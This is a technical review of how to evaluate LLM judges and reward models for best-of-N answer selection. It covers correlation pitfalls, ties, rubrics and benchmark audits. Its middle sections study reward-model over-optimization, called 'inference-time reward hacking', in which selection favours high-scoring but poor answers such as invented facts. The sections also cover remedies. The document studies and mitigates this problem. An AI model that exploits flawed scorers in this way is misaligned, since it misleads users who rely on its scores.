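Researchers often validate a judge by pooling answers to many prompts and correlating all the scores with the reference labels. This mixes the ability to tell easy prompts from hard ones with the ability to tell better answers to the same prompt from worse ones. The shop owner might get some complaints that are easy to answer well, such as a question about opening hours, and others to which every draft reply is mediocre. A judge that gives every reply to an easy complaint an 8 and every reply to a hard one a 4 will agree well with the labels overall, but it can't help the owner choose between replies to the same complaint.

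To separate the two abilities, split each score and each quality into the prompt's average and the candidate's difference from that average:

$$S_{x,i} = \bar S_x + \Delta S_{x,i}, \qquad q_{x,i} = \bar q_x + \Delta q_{x,i}.$$

If a share $b$ of the variance lies between prompts, for both scores and qualities, the overall correlation is

$$r_{\text{overall}} = b\, r_{\text{between}} + (1-b)\, r_{\text{within}},$$

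where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the prompt averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ that of the differences. Only the differences affect which candidate wins.

Suppose $b$ is 0.8. One judge has a between-prompt correlation of 0.9 and a within-prompt correlation of 0. For a second judge, these correlations are 0.65 and 1. Both judges have an overall correlation of 0.72, although the first chooses no better than chance and the second chooses perfectly. Landesberg states more generally that any overall correlation strictly between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0 to 1.

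A judge can do well on pooled yes-or-no verdicts by recognizing which criteria are hard to meet. Accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, as in RABench or RewardBench, avoids this problem.

Recalibrating the scores can't fix a weak within-prompt correlation either, because any correction that preserves their order leaves the same candidate on top.

### The cost of ties

The normal model leaves out the ties that whole-number scores produce. In an example from Landesberg, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. A random choice among them has an expected quality of

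$$\frac{0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68}{4} \approx 0.74,$$

compared with 0.90 for the best candidate, so recovery is zero. If the judge tied only the first two and scored the others lower, the expected quality would be 0.80 and recovery about 37 percent. The judge made no mistake about the order in either case. It simply failed to distinguish candidates whose difference mattered.

Landesberg also calculated how a coarser scale affects recovery when the judge's underlying noise stays the same. Recovery was 57.6 percent with continuous scores, 54.9 percent with 20 levels, 51.1 percent with 10 and 40.8 percent with 5. On these figures, a ten-point scale like DeepSeek-GRM's loses much less recovery than a five-point scale like RewardAnything's. Voting can reduce the loss, which is larger if a judge uses only part of its scale, as many do.

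### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the normal model, a judge with any positive correlation with true quality keeps improving the choice as $N$ grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) began the systematic study of cases where this fails. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then selected answers by their scores. As selection became stronger, true quality first rose and then fell, an effect known as over-optimization.

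Their formula for best-of-$N$ selection is

$$\text{gain} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

The quantity $d$ measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's ordinary ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, it reaches its peak of 1.0 at about 150 candidates. Four candidates give a gain of 0.64, and 60,000 give about the same. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline after the peak.

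Ordinary random noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues point out that if a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score always implies a higher expected quality. They suspect instead that the highest-scoring answers differ from those the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding it beyond the point where it helps.

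Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, constructs an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model can give only five different answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The scores are nearly right for a, b and c, which make up 96 percent of all answers. The two rare answers, d and e, are poor but score highest. In the shop owner's case, e might be a reply that promises delivery at nine tomorrow morning, a time the model made up.

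Best-of-$N$ returns answer $i$ if no candidate scores higher and at least one candidate is $i$. The probability of this is

$$F_i^N - F_{i-1}^N,$$

where $F_i$ is the total probability of the answers that score no higher than $i$, and $F_{i-1}$ the total for those that score lower. For c, this is $0.96^N - 0.80^N$. Multiplying each answer's probability by its quality and adding up gives the expected quality of the choice:

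| $N$ | Expected score | Expected quality | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | n/a |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 88% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 76% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 56% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 8% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | −21% |

The average quality of the chosen answer peaks at eight candidates, then falls towards 0.10, the quality of answer e, while the score keeps rising. With 87 or more candidates, the chosen answer is worse on average than a random one. Answer e is chosen whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 4 percent of the time with eight candidates and 72 percent of the time with 256.

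The correlation between score and quality in this example is 0.93, so the normal model would predict a recovery of 93 percent for every $N$. Correlation is an average over all the answers, so errors in 4 percent of them barely affect it, but selection from a large set picks those answers.

Adding candidates can also lower quality from the start. Wahi includes a second scorer that gives its highest score, 0.90, to *a*, the common but worthless answer. With this scorer, expected quality falls from 0.31 with one candidate to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four. This fault is easier to discover because half of the answers in any sample would reveal it.

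### How the shape of the errors matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general formula that shows which errors matter at each $N$. Let $u$ be an answer's rank by score among all possible answers to the prompt, so that $u = 0.99$ means it outscores 99 percent of them, and let $Q(u)$ be the average quality of answers at that rank. The expected quality of the choice is

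$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is the weight that selection gives to each rank. The top 1 percent of answers get 4 percent of the weight with 4 candidates and 47 percent with 64. So $V(N)$ can fall only if $Q(u)$ falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-scoring answers are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

Whether this happens depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose quality has an upper and a lower limit, and the score is quality plus an independent error. An extremely high score must then come mostly from a large error. With normal errors, very large ones are so rare that even slightly higher quality makes such a score much more likely, so the top-scoring candidates tend to be good and the quality of the chosen one keeps improving with $N$. With Laplace errors, whose large values are more common, the improvement levels off. With still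 heavier tails, enormous errors are common enough that an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and the choice eventually becomes no better than random.

In a fourth case, which may be more realistic for language models, the judge's errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones. Most of the extreme scores then go to bad answers, so choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. A judge might behave this way if it scores clear, correct replies consistently but sometimes gives very high scores to confident nonsense.

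Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that is too strong. They claim that for any bounded measure of quality, expected quality can change direction at most once as $N$ grows. In one counterexample, the lowest-scoring 50 percent of answers have quality 0, the next 49 percent have quality 1, the next 0.99 percent have quality 0, and the top 0.01 percent have quality 1. Expected quality then rises to 0.93 with six candidates, falls to about 0.06 with 500, and rises to 0.99 with 50,000. Gui and colleagues prove a weaker result that allows for such cases, which is that $V(N)$ can't change direction more often than $Q(u)$ does.

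### Limiting the number of candidates

The most direct remedy is to stop adding candidates before quality falls. To find the right number of candidates, a user needs answers with both scores and reliable quality labels. Gui and colleagues split such a set in two. On one half, they check whether the top-scoring answers to each prompt are worse than average and, if so, choose the $N$ that works best. They use the other half to test whether this limit helps.

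They applied the method to 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a programming test, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. Compared with always using all 32 answers, limiting $N$ raised the share of correct choices by about 9 percentage points in these six combinations and by under 1 point across all 65. Ordinary accuracy at ranking answers predicted almost as well where a limit would help. On this evidence, severe over-optimization with up to 32 candidates is uncommon, but it is worth checking for when selecting code.

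We can't learn from the labels what happens when $N$ exceeds the number of answers tested. A set of 32 answers per prompt may contain no example of an error that usually determines which of 1,000 answers is chosen. Rare errors matter less when $N$ is small. If a judge badly overrates one answer in 200, the probability that at least one such answer appears among 12 candidates is $1 - 0.995^{12}$, or about 6 percent. A shop owner who generates a dozen replies therefore has little to fear from rare errors and more from common ones, which a few dozen labelled replies can reveal.

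HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, also starts with answers whose scores and true qualities are known. It converts the scores to ranks and solves an equation for the $N$ at which expected quality stops improving. Because it looks for a single turning point, it could return the wrong one when there are two, as in the example with two turns.

HedgeTune can also tune gentler forms of selection, such as soft best-of-$N$, which picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is now the raw score. A higher score makes a candidate more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. With the shop's original scores of 6, 8, 8 and 3 and $\lambda = 1$, the replies would win 6, 47, 47 and 0.3 percent of the time. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-$N$.

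Best-of-Poisson instead uses a random number of candidates, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$. By adjusting $\mu$ alone, a user can set the average number of candidates to any value above one, such as 5.5, and so control the strength of selection. Khalaf and colleagues show that this method comes very close to the theoretically best trade-off between a high expected score and staying near the model's ordinary answers. Because that trade-off is defined using the imperfect score, Best-of-Poisson prevents over-optimization only if the user chooses $\mu$ well.

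In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a scorer that was accurate for 95 percent of 60,000 answers but reversed the ranking of the top 5 percent. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with the best $\lambda$ gave 10 percent higher true quality than ordinary best-of-$N$. In tests with small trained reward models, tuning $\lambda$ also avoided the decline in true quality. When higher scores from a reward model meant lower true quality throughout, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the scores.

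Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the quality labels from a stronger but more expensive judge. This is practical, but it protects only against errors that the two judges don't share. For a custom criterion, the user's own labels are safer.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic selection lowers the score of any answer that the reward model may not understand. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the adjusted score

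$$\tilde s = s - \lambda \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ estimates the uncertainty about an answer and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To obtain $\alpha$, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so its error serves as $\alpha$.

This method trains the network without quality labels, using only prompts and ordinary answers from the model that generates the candidates. But it requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which companies usually don't provide if they offer their models only through a web interface. The user also has to choose $\lambda$, and finding a good value requires some quality labels.

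The researchers selected among up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct choices at the best $N$ and at $N = 512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
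|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Score and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but on the two harder tests the best method was to choose the most typical answer without using the reward model's score. The reward model evidently scored answers poorly there, and a better one might have helped more than the penalty did. Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In the researchers' example, with the penalty, a short, correct solution that has the required final line is chosen over a long, wrong one that lacks it.

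The penalty, like DeepSeek's filter for evaluations, could work against a user with an unusual criterion. For example, it could work against the shop owner who wants at most one sentence of apology if the model that drafts the replies nearly always apologizes at length. An earlier form of pessimism keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to that of the model's ordinary answers. According to Yu, Wu and Block, this is too conservative in practice because it makes unusual answers less likely to be selected even when the reward model is right about them.

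## Experiments that test the selected answers

Labeling the quality of every candidate is expensive, so most experiments on a judge's choices use checkable answers, a general notion of quality or another language model's scores. Few use a criterion that a user wrote.

### The Chatbot Arena audit

In March 2026, Landesberg published an audit based on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For each prompt, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote three candidate answers, two with the same instructions and one with different ones, and the 405-billion-parameter version wrote a fourth. GPT-5 scored each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

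| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation with the reference scores | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Top-1 accuracy (random choice: 25%) | 31.6% |
| Pairs of answers with the same score | 67% |

A team that looked only at the overall correlation might accept this judge, although it captured about a fifth of the possible improvement. The overall figure is higher mainly because prompts differed from one another far more than answers to the same prompt did. Differences between prompts made up 74 percent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the reference scores. The within-prompt part of the overall correlation is therefore only

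$$\sqrt{(1-0.74)(1-0.81)} \times 0.27 \approx 0.06.$$

The other 0.41 comes from telling prompts apart.

With normally distributed scores and no ties, a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 should give a recovery of 27 percent. Landesberg attributes the six-point shortfall largely to ties. GPT-5 could have used 101 different scores but used only about 20. Rounding its scores to 20 levels left recovery unchanged, which Landesberg takes as evidence that coarse scores are not the whole problem. But the scores already had about 20 levels, so the rounding changed almost nothing and the test can't show whether coarseness is the whole problem.

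Voting, which averages five scores for each answer, removed most ties for first place but improved accuracy only a little. In a sample of 500 prompts, it reduced the share with a tie from 99 to 29 percent and raised accuracy from 48.4 to 51.4 percent. Scoring each answer once, then rescoring the top two only if they were less than 10 points apart, achieved 87 percent of the improvement with 7.7 evaluations per prompt instead of 20.

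In the audit, Landesberg instructed GPT-5 to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and to return only a number. These are general qualities, so the audit does not test custom criteria. Because GPT-5 gave no explanation, the main result also provides little evidence about reasoning reward models. In a side experiment on 300 prompts, reasoning step by step before scoring lowered accuracy from 39 to 35 percent, a difference of about twelve prompts that could be due to chance.

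### Five judges

Landesberg repeated the test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, so the simple theory predicts these results well. It is less accurate when one answer is right and the rest are wrong. On 300 questions from RewardBench 2, a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 corresponded to a recovery of 86.7 percent.

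The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 is surprisingly large for two closely related models. GPT-5 did far better in another of Landesberg's tests, where it scored four candidates for each of 40 prompts and recovered 79.8 percent. The main result's margin of error is 2.2 points with 5,000 prompts, which corresponds to about 25 points with 40, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 21 percent. The paper gives no other explanation. It also doesn't identify who or what assigned the main reference scores, although a remark in an appendix implies that people did. The audit shows convincingly that overall correlation can mislead, but 21 percent is a poor estimate of how well GPT-5 can choose.

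A smaller test was closer to the shop owner's situation because one model wrote all four candidates for each prompt. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's, but its choices recovered only 2.2 percent. The test had 24 prompts, so the true recovery could be 30 percentage points higher.

### Scoring answers or comparing them

Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare two answers directly instead of scoring each one. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. GPT-5 could evidently tell apart many answers it had scored the same. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, it almost always picked a winner in the direct comparison, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time.

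These recoveries are somewhat too high, because 500 of the pairs were controls that matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. GPT-5 got nearly all of them right. The size of the effect can be estimated, since both published recoveries fit the formula

$$\text{recovery} = 2p - 1,$$

where $p$ is the share of correct choices and a tie counts as half. For direct comparison, $p$ is 0.806, which gives 0.612. Under this formula every pair has equal weight, so removing 500 perfect results leaves a recovery of

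$$\frac{0.612 \times 7000 - 500}{6500} \approx 0.58.$$

The same correction lowers the recovery from separate scores to about 15 percent, so the controls inflate both figures but do not explain the gap between them.

The advantage of pairwise judging did not carry over to stricter tests with four candidates, in which the judge compared all six pairs. GPT-4.1 mini's recovery was 26.2 percent with separate scores and 12.3 percent with comparisons. GPT-5's was 79.8 percent with separate scores and 68.6 percent with comparisons. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. But these tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, which implies margins of error of roughly 16 and 25 points, so both differences could be chance. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery was higher with comparisons (51.3 percent) than with separate scores (20.7 percent), but almost none of those prompts had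 all six comparisons. It is still unclear whether pairwise judging helps with four candidates.

A judge can also read all the candidates at once. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GenSelect* on 256 competition mathematics problems whose final answers a program or a model can check against known results. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote 64 solutions to each problem and then judged them. Since 64 solutions would not fit into one prompt, it picked a winner from each group of 16 and then chose among the four winners. The recoveries below are calculated from the published accuracies.

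| Way of choosing among 64 solutions | Correct | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60.0% | 0% |
| Most common final answer | 68.4% | 33% |
| Separate evaluation of each solution | 69.1% | 36% |
| GenSelect, one run | 72.1% | 48% |
| GenSelect, majority of eight runs | 73.4% | 53% |
| Any correct solution, if there is one | 85.2% | 100% |

With one run, reading the solutions together scored 3 points higher than evaluating them separately, a difference of about eight problems. Group size hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 72.1 and 72.6 percent with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Larger groups save much computation, because 64 solutions need only five comparisons in groups of 16 but 63 in pairs.

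The result may not extend to tasks without a checkable answer, because Toshniwal and colleagues told the judge to start by grouping the solutions by their final answers. The shop owner's replies have no final answers to group. If 40 of 64 solutions end in the same number, that agreement is useful evidence that a judge reading one solution at a time doesn't have.

Generating more candidates is sometimes a better use of computation than judging them. With DeepSeek-R1-0528, a stronger model, choosing the most common answer among eight solutions gave 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent for four solutions and four GenSelect runs. With four times as much computation, GenSelect reached 87.1 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for the most common answer. The follow-up *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to do this selection. The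 trained model consistently beat both choosing the most common answer and the untrained method, with larger gains in mathematics than in code.

For long texts, *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) also found that language models did significantly better when they picked the best answer directly than when they scored each one. The benchmark counted ties as errors, so the difference would be smaller if ties were broken at random. It also showed that most models trained specifically as judges had learned to compare pairs so narrowly that they could not produce a valid verdict in any other format.

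### Choosing by a rubric

The experiments described so far used general instructions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that were given a separate weighted rubric for each question. Two small models wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to each of 200 science questions and 200 medical questions. A judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B-A3B, read one answer at a time with the full rubric and scored it from 0 to 100. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the selected answer on each rubric item.

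The chosen answers beat a single ordinary answer in all 32 combinations of writer, judge, subject and number of candidates. The average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40, while the average quality of all the candidates barely changed. The normal model predicts a similar rise, to about 16.4 points, because the expected maximum of 40 standard normal values is about 2.1 times that of 4. Over-optimization is not visible in these averages, at least up to 40 candidates.

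The judge and the grader used the same rubric, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred the chosen answers. GPT-OSS-20B and the grader also come from the same company and may share some errors. The experiment had no judge that chose by general quality alone, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether more accurate judgments lead to better selections. Their selection experiment used one format throughout, a single overall score with no written reasoning. They did compare accuracy with the results of training, and more accurate judges did not always produce better models. In 10 of 16 comparisons, judges that scored each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better models than judges that answered yes or no, although their judgments were not consistently more accurate. The 0-to-10 scores also had fewer ties in all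 eight training settings, which would probably help selection too.

Before training CE-RM, Hu and colleagues ran a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of criteria. Qwen3-Max scored answers in three ways: without stated criteria, with criteria it wrote separately for each answer, and with one set it wrote from the question and applied to every answer. The figures are accuracy in percent.

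| Benchmark | Answers per question | No stated criteria | New criteria for each answer | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | 90.0 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 4 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| RM-Bench | 6 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

Shared criteria added about 3 points on the two benchmarks with more answers per question and almost nothing on the first benchmark. Hu and colleagues conclude that shared criteria become more useful as the number of answers grows. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and the first left little room for improvement.

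Rubrics also helped in *C2* (2026), which compares a reward model that uses rubrics with a reasoning reward model that doesn't. Both started from Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the candidates. The version with rubrics made better choices on all five benchmarks at every number of candidates. With 16 candidates, it led by 3.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 2.4 on MATH500, both of which have checkable answers. The two reward models had different training, so the rubrics may not account for the whole lead.

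Criteria can also make a judge worse. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a judge did worse with simple rubrics than with none. A language model had written those rubrics without seeing any answers. Hu and colleagues' shared criteria were also written from the question alone, so writing criteria this way is not always harmful. It is safest to test a judge with and without a particular set of criteria.

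### Benchmarks with several candidates

Some benchmarks imitate best-of-$N$ selection with fixed lists of answers. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 3,000 prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had 14 language models answer them. Each list has one winner and at least two losers, and a judge passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser. GPT-4o passed 63.9 percent of the helpfulness lists, but got 81.5 percent right when it compared answers in pairs. Across all the reward models and both goals (helpfulness and harmlessness), accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower on lists than on pairs.

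Most of this drop occurs because a judge has to get more comparisons right to pick the best answer from a list. If a judge is right on 81.5 percent of pairs and its errors are independent, it will prefer the best answer to both of two worse ones $0.815^2$ of the time, or about 66 percent. The lower score on lists therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o judged less carefully when there were more answers. The same caution applies to *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which reports that accuracy fell when judges had to find one verified answer among four to seven flawed ones instead of comparing single pairs.

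The reference in RMB is another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which listed five key features of a good answer for each prompt and scored the answers by them. On a sample of 200 pairs, its preferences matched those of human annotators about three quarters of the time for helpfulness and 78 percent of the time for harmlessness.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether their benchmark, RMB, predicts how well reward models select answers. They had scalar reward models choose the best of five answers and measured the chosen answers on other benchmarks. Models that ranked higher on RMB tended to choose better answers. RMB's lists generally predicted this better than its pairs, while rankings from the original RewardBench predicted it poorly. The researchers did not repeat the test with generative judges.

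*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) found that small judges matched large ones on RewardBench but fell behind on a new benchmark that included choosing among several answers. This is another reason to be cautious about RewardBench.

CE-RM does well on two benchmarks that Hu and colleagues describe as best-of-$N$ tests. On RewardBench 2, it scored 74.6 percent, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 75.9 percent, and averaging four evaluations raised its score to 76.3 percent. On PPE Correctness, which consists of checkable tasks in mathematics, code, science and instruction following, the same averaging raised its score from 69.7 to 75.0 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the gain from averaging to broken ties. PPE Correctness is less direct evidence about selection because it seems to measure accuracy on pairs, since its results include models that can only compare two answers.

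### The untested combination

No published study appears to combine a reasoning reward model, handwritten criteria, scored examples and best-of-$N$ selection. *C2* uses a reasoning judge and tests selection, but its rubrics do not come from a user. Two other studies include examples but do not test selection.

*Autorubric* (2026) added five graded examples to a rubric for students' chemistry answers. Accuracy on 819 yes-or-no decisions rose from 78.0 to 80.7 percent. The examples corrected 54 wrong verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. The gain is modest, and the study does not show whether it would change which of several answers scores highest.

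*PersRM-R1* (2025) trained a reasoning reward model to recognize a person's preferences from samples of their writing. The model picked the preferred text in about 94 percent of pairs on two collections. The samples show how a person writes but have no scores, so the model can't learn from them how bad a particular fault is.

Selection for one person's taste can go wrong without such information. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used four general reward models to choose among up to 64 texts meant to resemble what a particular user would write. They achieved at most 23 percent of the possible gain, and on a collection of scholarly texts, selecting with one of them gave worse results than taking a single text. A ranking model built for personal preferences chose best on all nine collections. The paper measured quality by overlap with a reference text, so a good text with different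 wording would have scored low. Even so, the result fits the concern that a general standard of quality is a weak substitute for the user's own.

### An audit for a user's own criterion

The shop owner can test the whole combination on a small scale, first collecting about 40 old complaints and generating four replies to each with the same model and settings the shop will use. The candidates should be as similar to each other as they will be in practice, because the mix of candidates affects the measured recovery. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main audit, recovery rose from 21.0 to 67.2 percent with the same judge.

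The owner then labels all 160 replies from 0 to 10, in random order and before seeing any of the judge's scores. The label should reflect how glad the owner would be to send the reply, not how well it meets the written criterion. Labels based on the criterion would show whether the judge applies it correctly, but not whether the criterion leaves anything out. Relabelling 20 replies a week later shows how consistent the owner is.

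Next, the judge scores the replies twice, once with a prompt that contains the criterion and any scored examples, and once with a prompt that asks only how good the reply is. Everything else should be identical, including the model, scale and number of evaluations. A third run with the criterion but no examples would show whether the examples help.

The owner doesn't have to draw replies at random to measure random choice, because its expected quality is the average of the four labels. A tie for the highest score counts as the average label of the tied replies. Here are three invented complaints:

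| Complaint | Owner's labels | Random choice | Best reply | Chosen with criterion | Chosen without criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 7, 3, 8, 6 | 6.0 | 8 | 7.5 (tie) | 7 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 2, 8 | 5.0 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | | 5.67 | 8.33 | 7.17 | 7.00 |

With the criterion, recovery is

$$\frac{7.17 - 5.67}{8.33 - 5.67} \approx 56\%,$$

and without it, recovery is 50 percent. Both judges beat random choice, but three complaints can't show that the criterion helps. It gained 3 points on the first, gained half a point on the second and lost 3 on the third.

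To judge whether a difference is real, the owner can subtract the two chosen labels for each complaint and calculate the standard deviation of the differences. With $n$ complaints, the margin of error of the average difference is about

$$1.96 \times \frac{\text{sd}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the standard deviation is 2 points, 40 complaints give a margin of error of 0.62 points. In this example the best reply beats random choice by 2.67 points, so the margin is about 23 percentage points of recovery. An audit of this size can identify a criterion that makes a large difference or a judge that is nearly useless. Reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 215 complaints.

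If recovery is low, the owner can use the number of ties to decide what to try next. When many replies share the top score, the owner can average several evaluations or have the judge compare the replies directly. When there are few ties, either the judge is misapplying the criterion or the criterion doesn't express what the owner wants. The complaints where the chosen reply scored far below the best one are the most useful to read, because the written evaluation often shows which. In complaint 3, for example, the owner might find that the criterion never mentions the quality that earned the best reply its 8.

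After changing the criterion, the owner needs new complaints for the final test, because a criterion adjusted to fit the first 40 will look better on them than it really is. The test should also use as many candidates per complaint as the shop will generate in practice.
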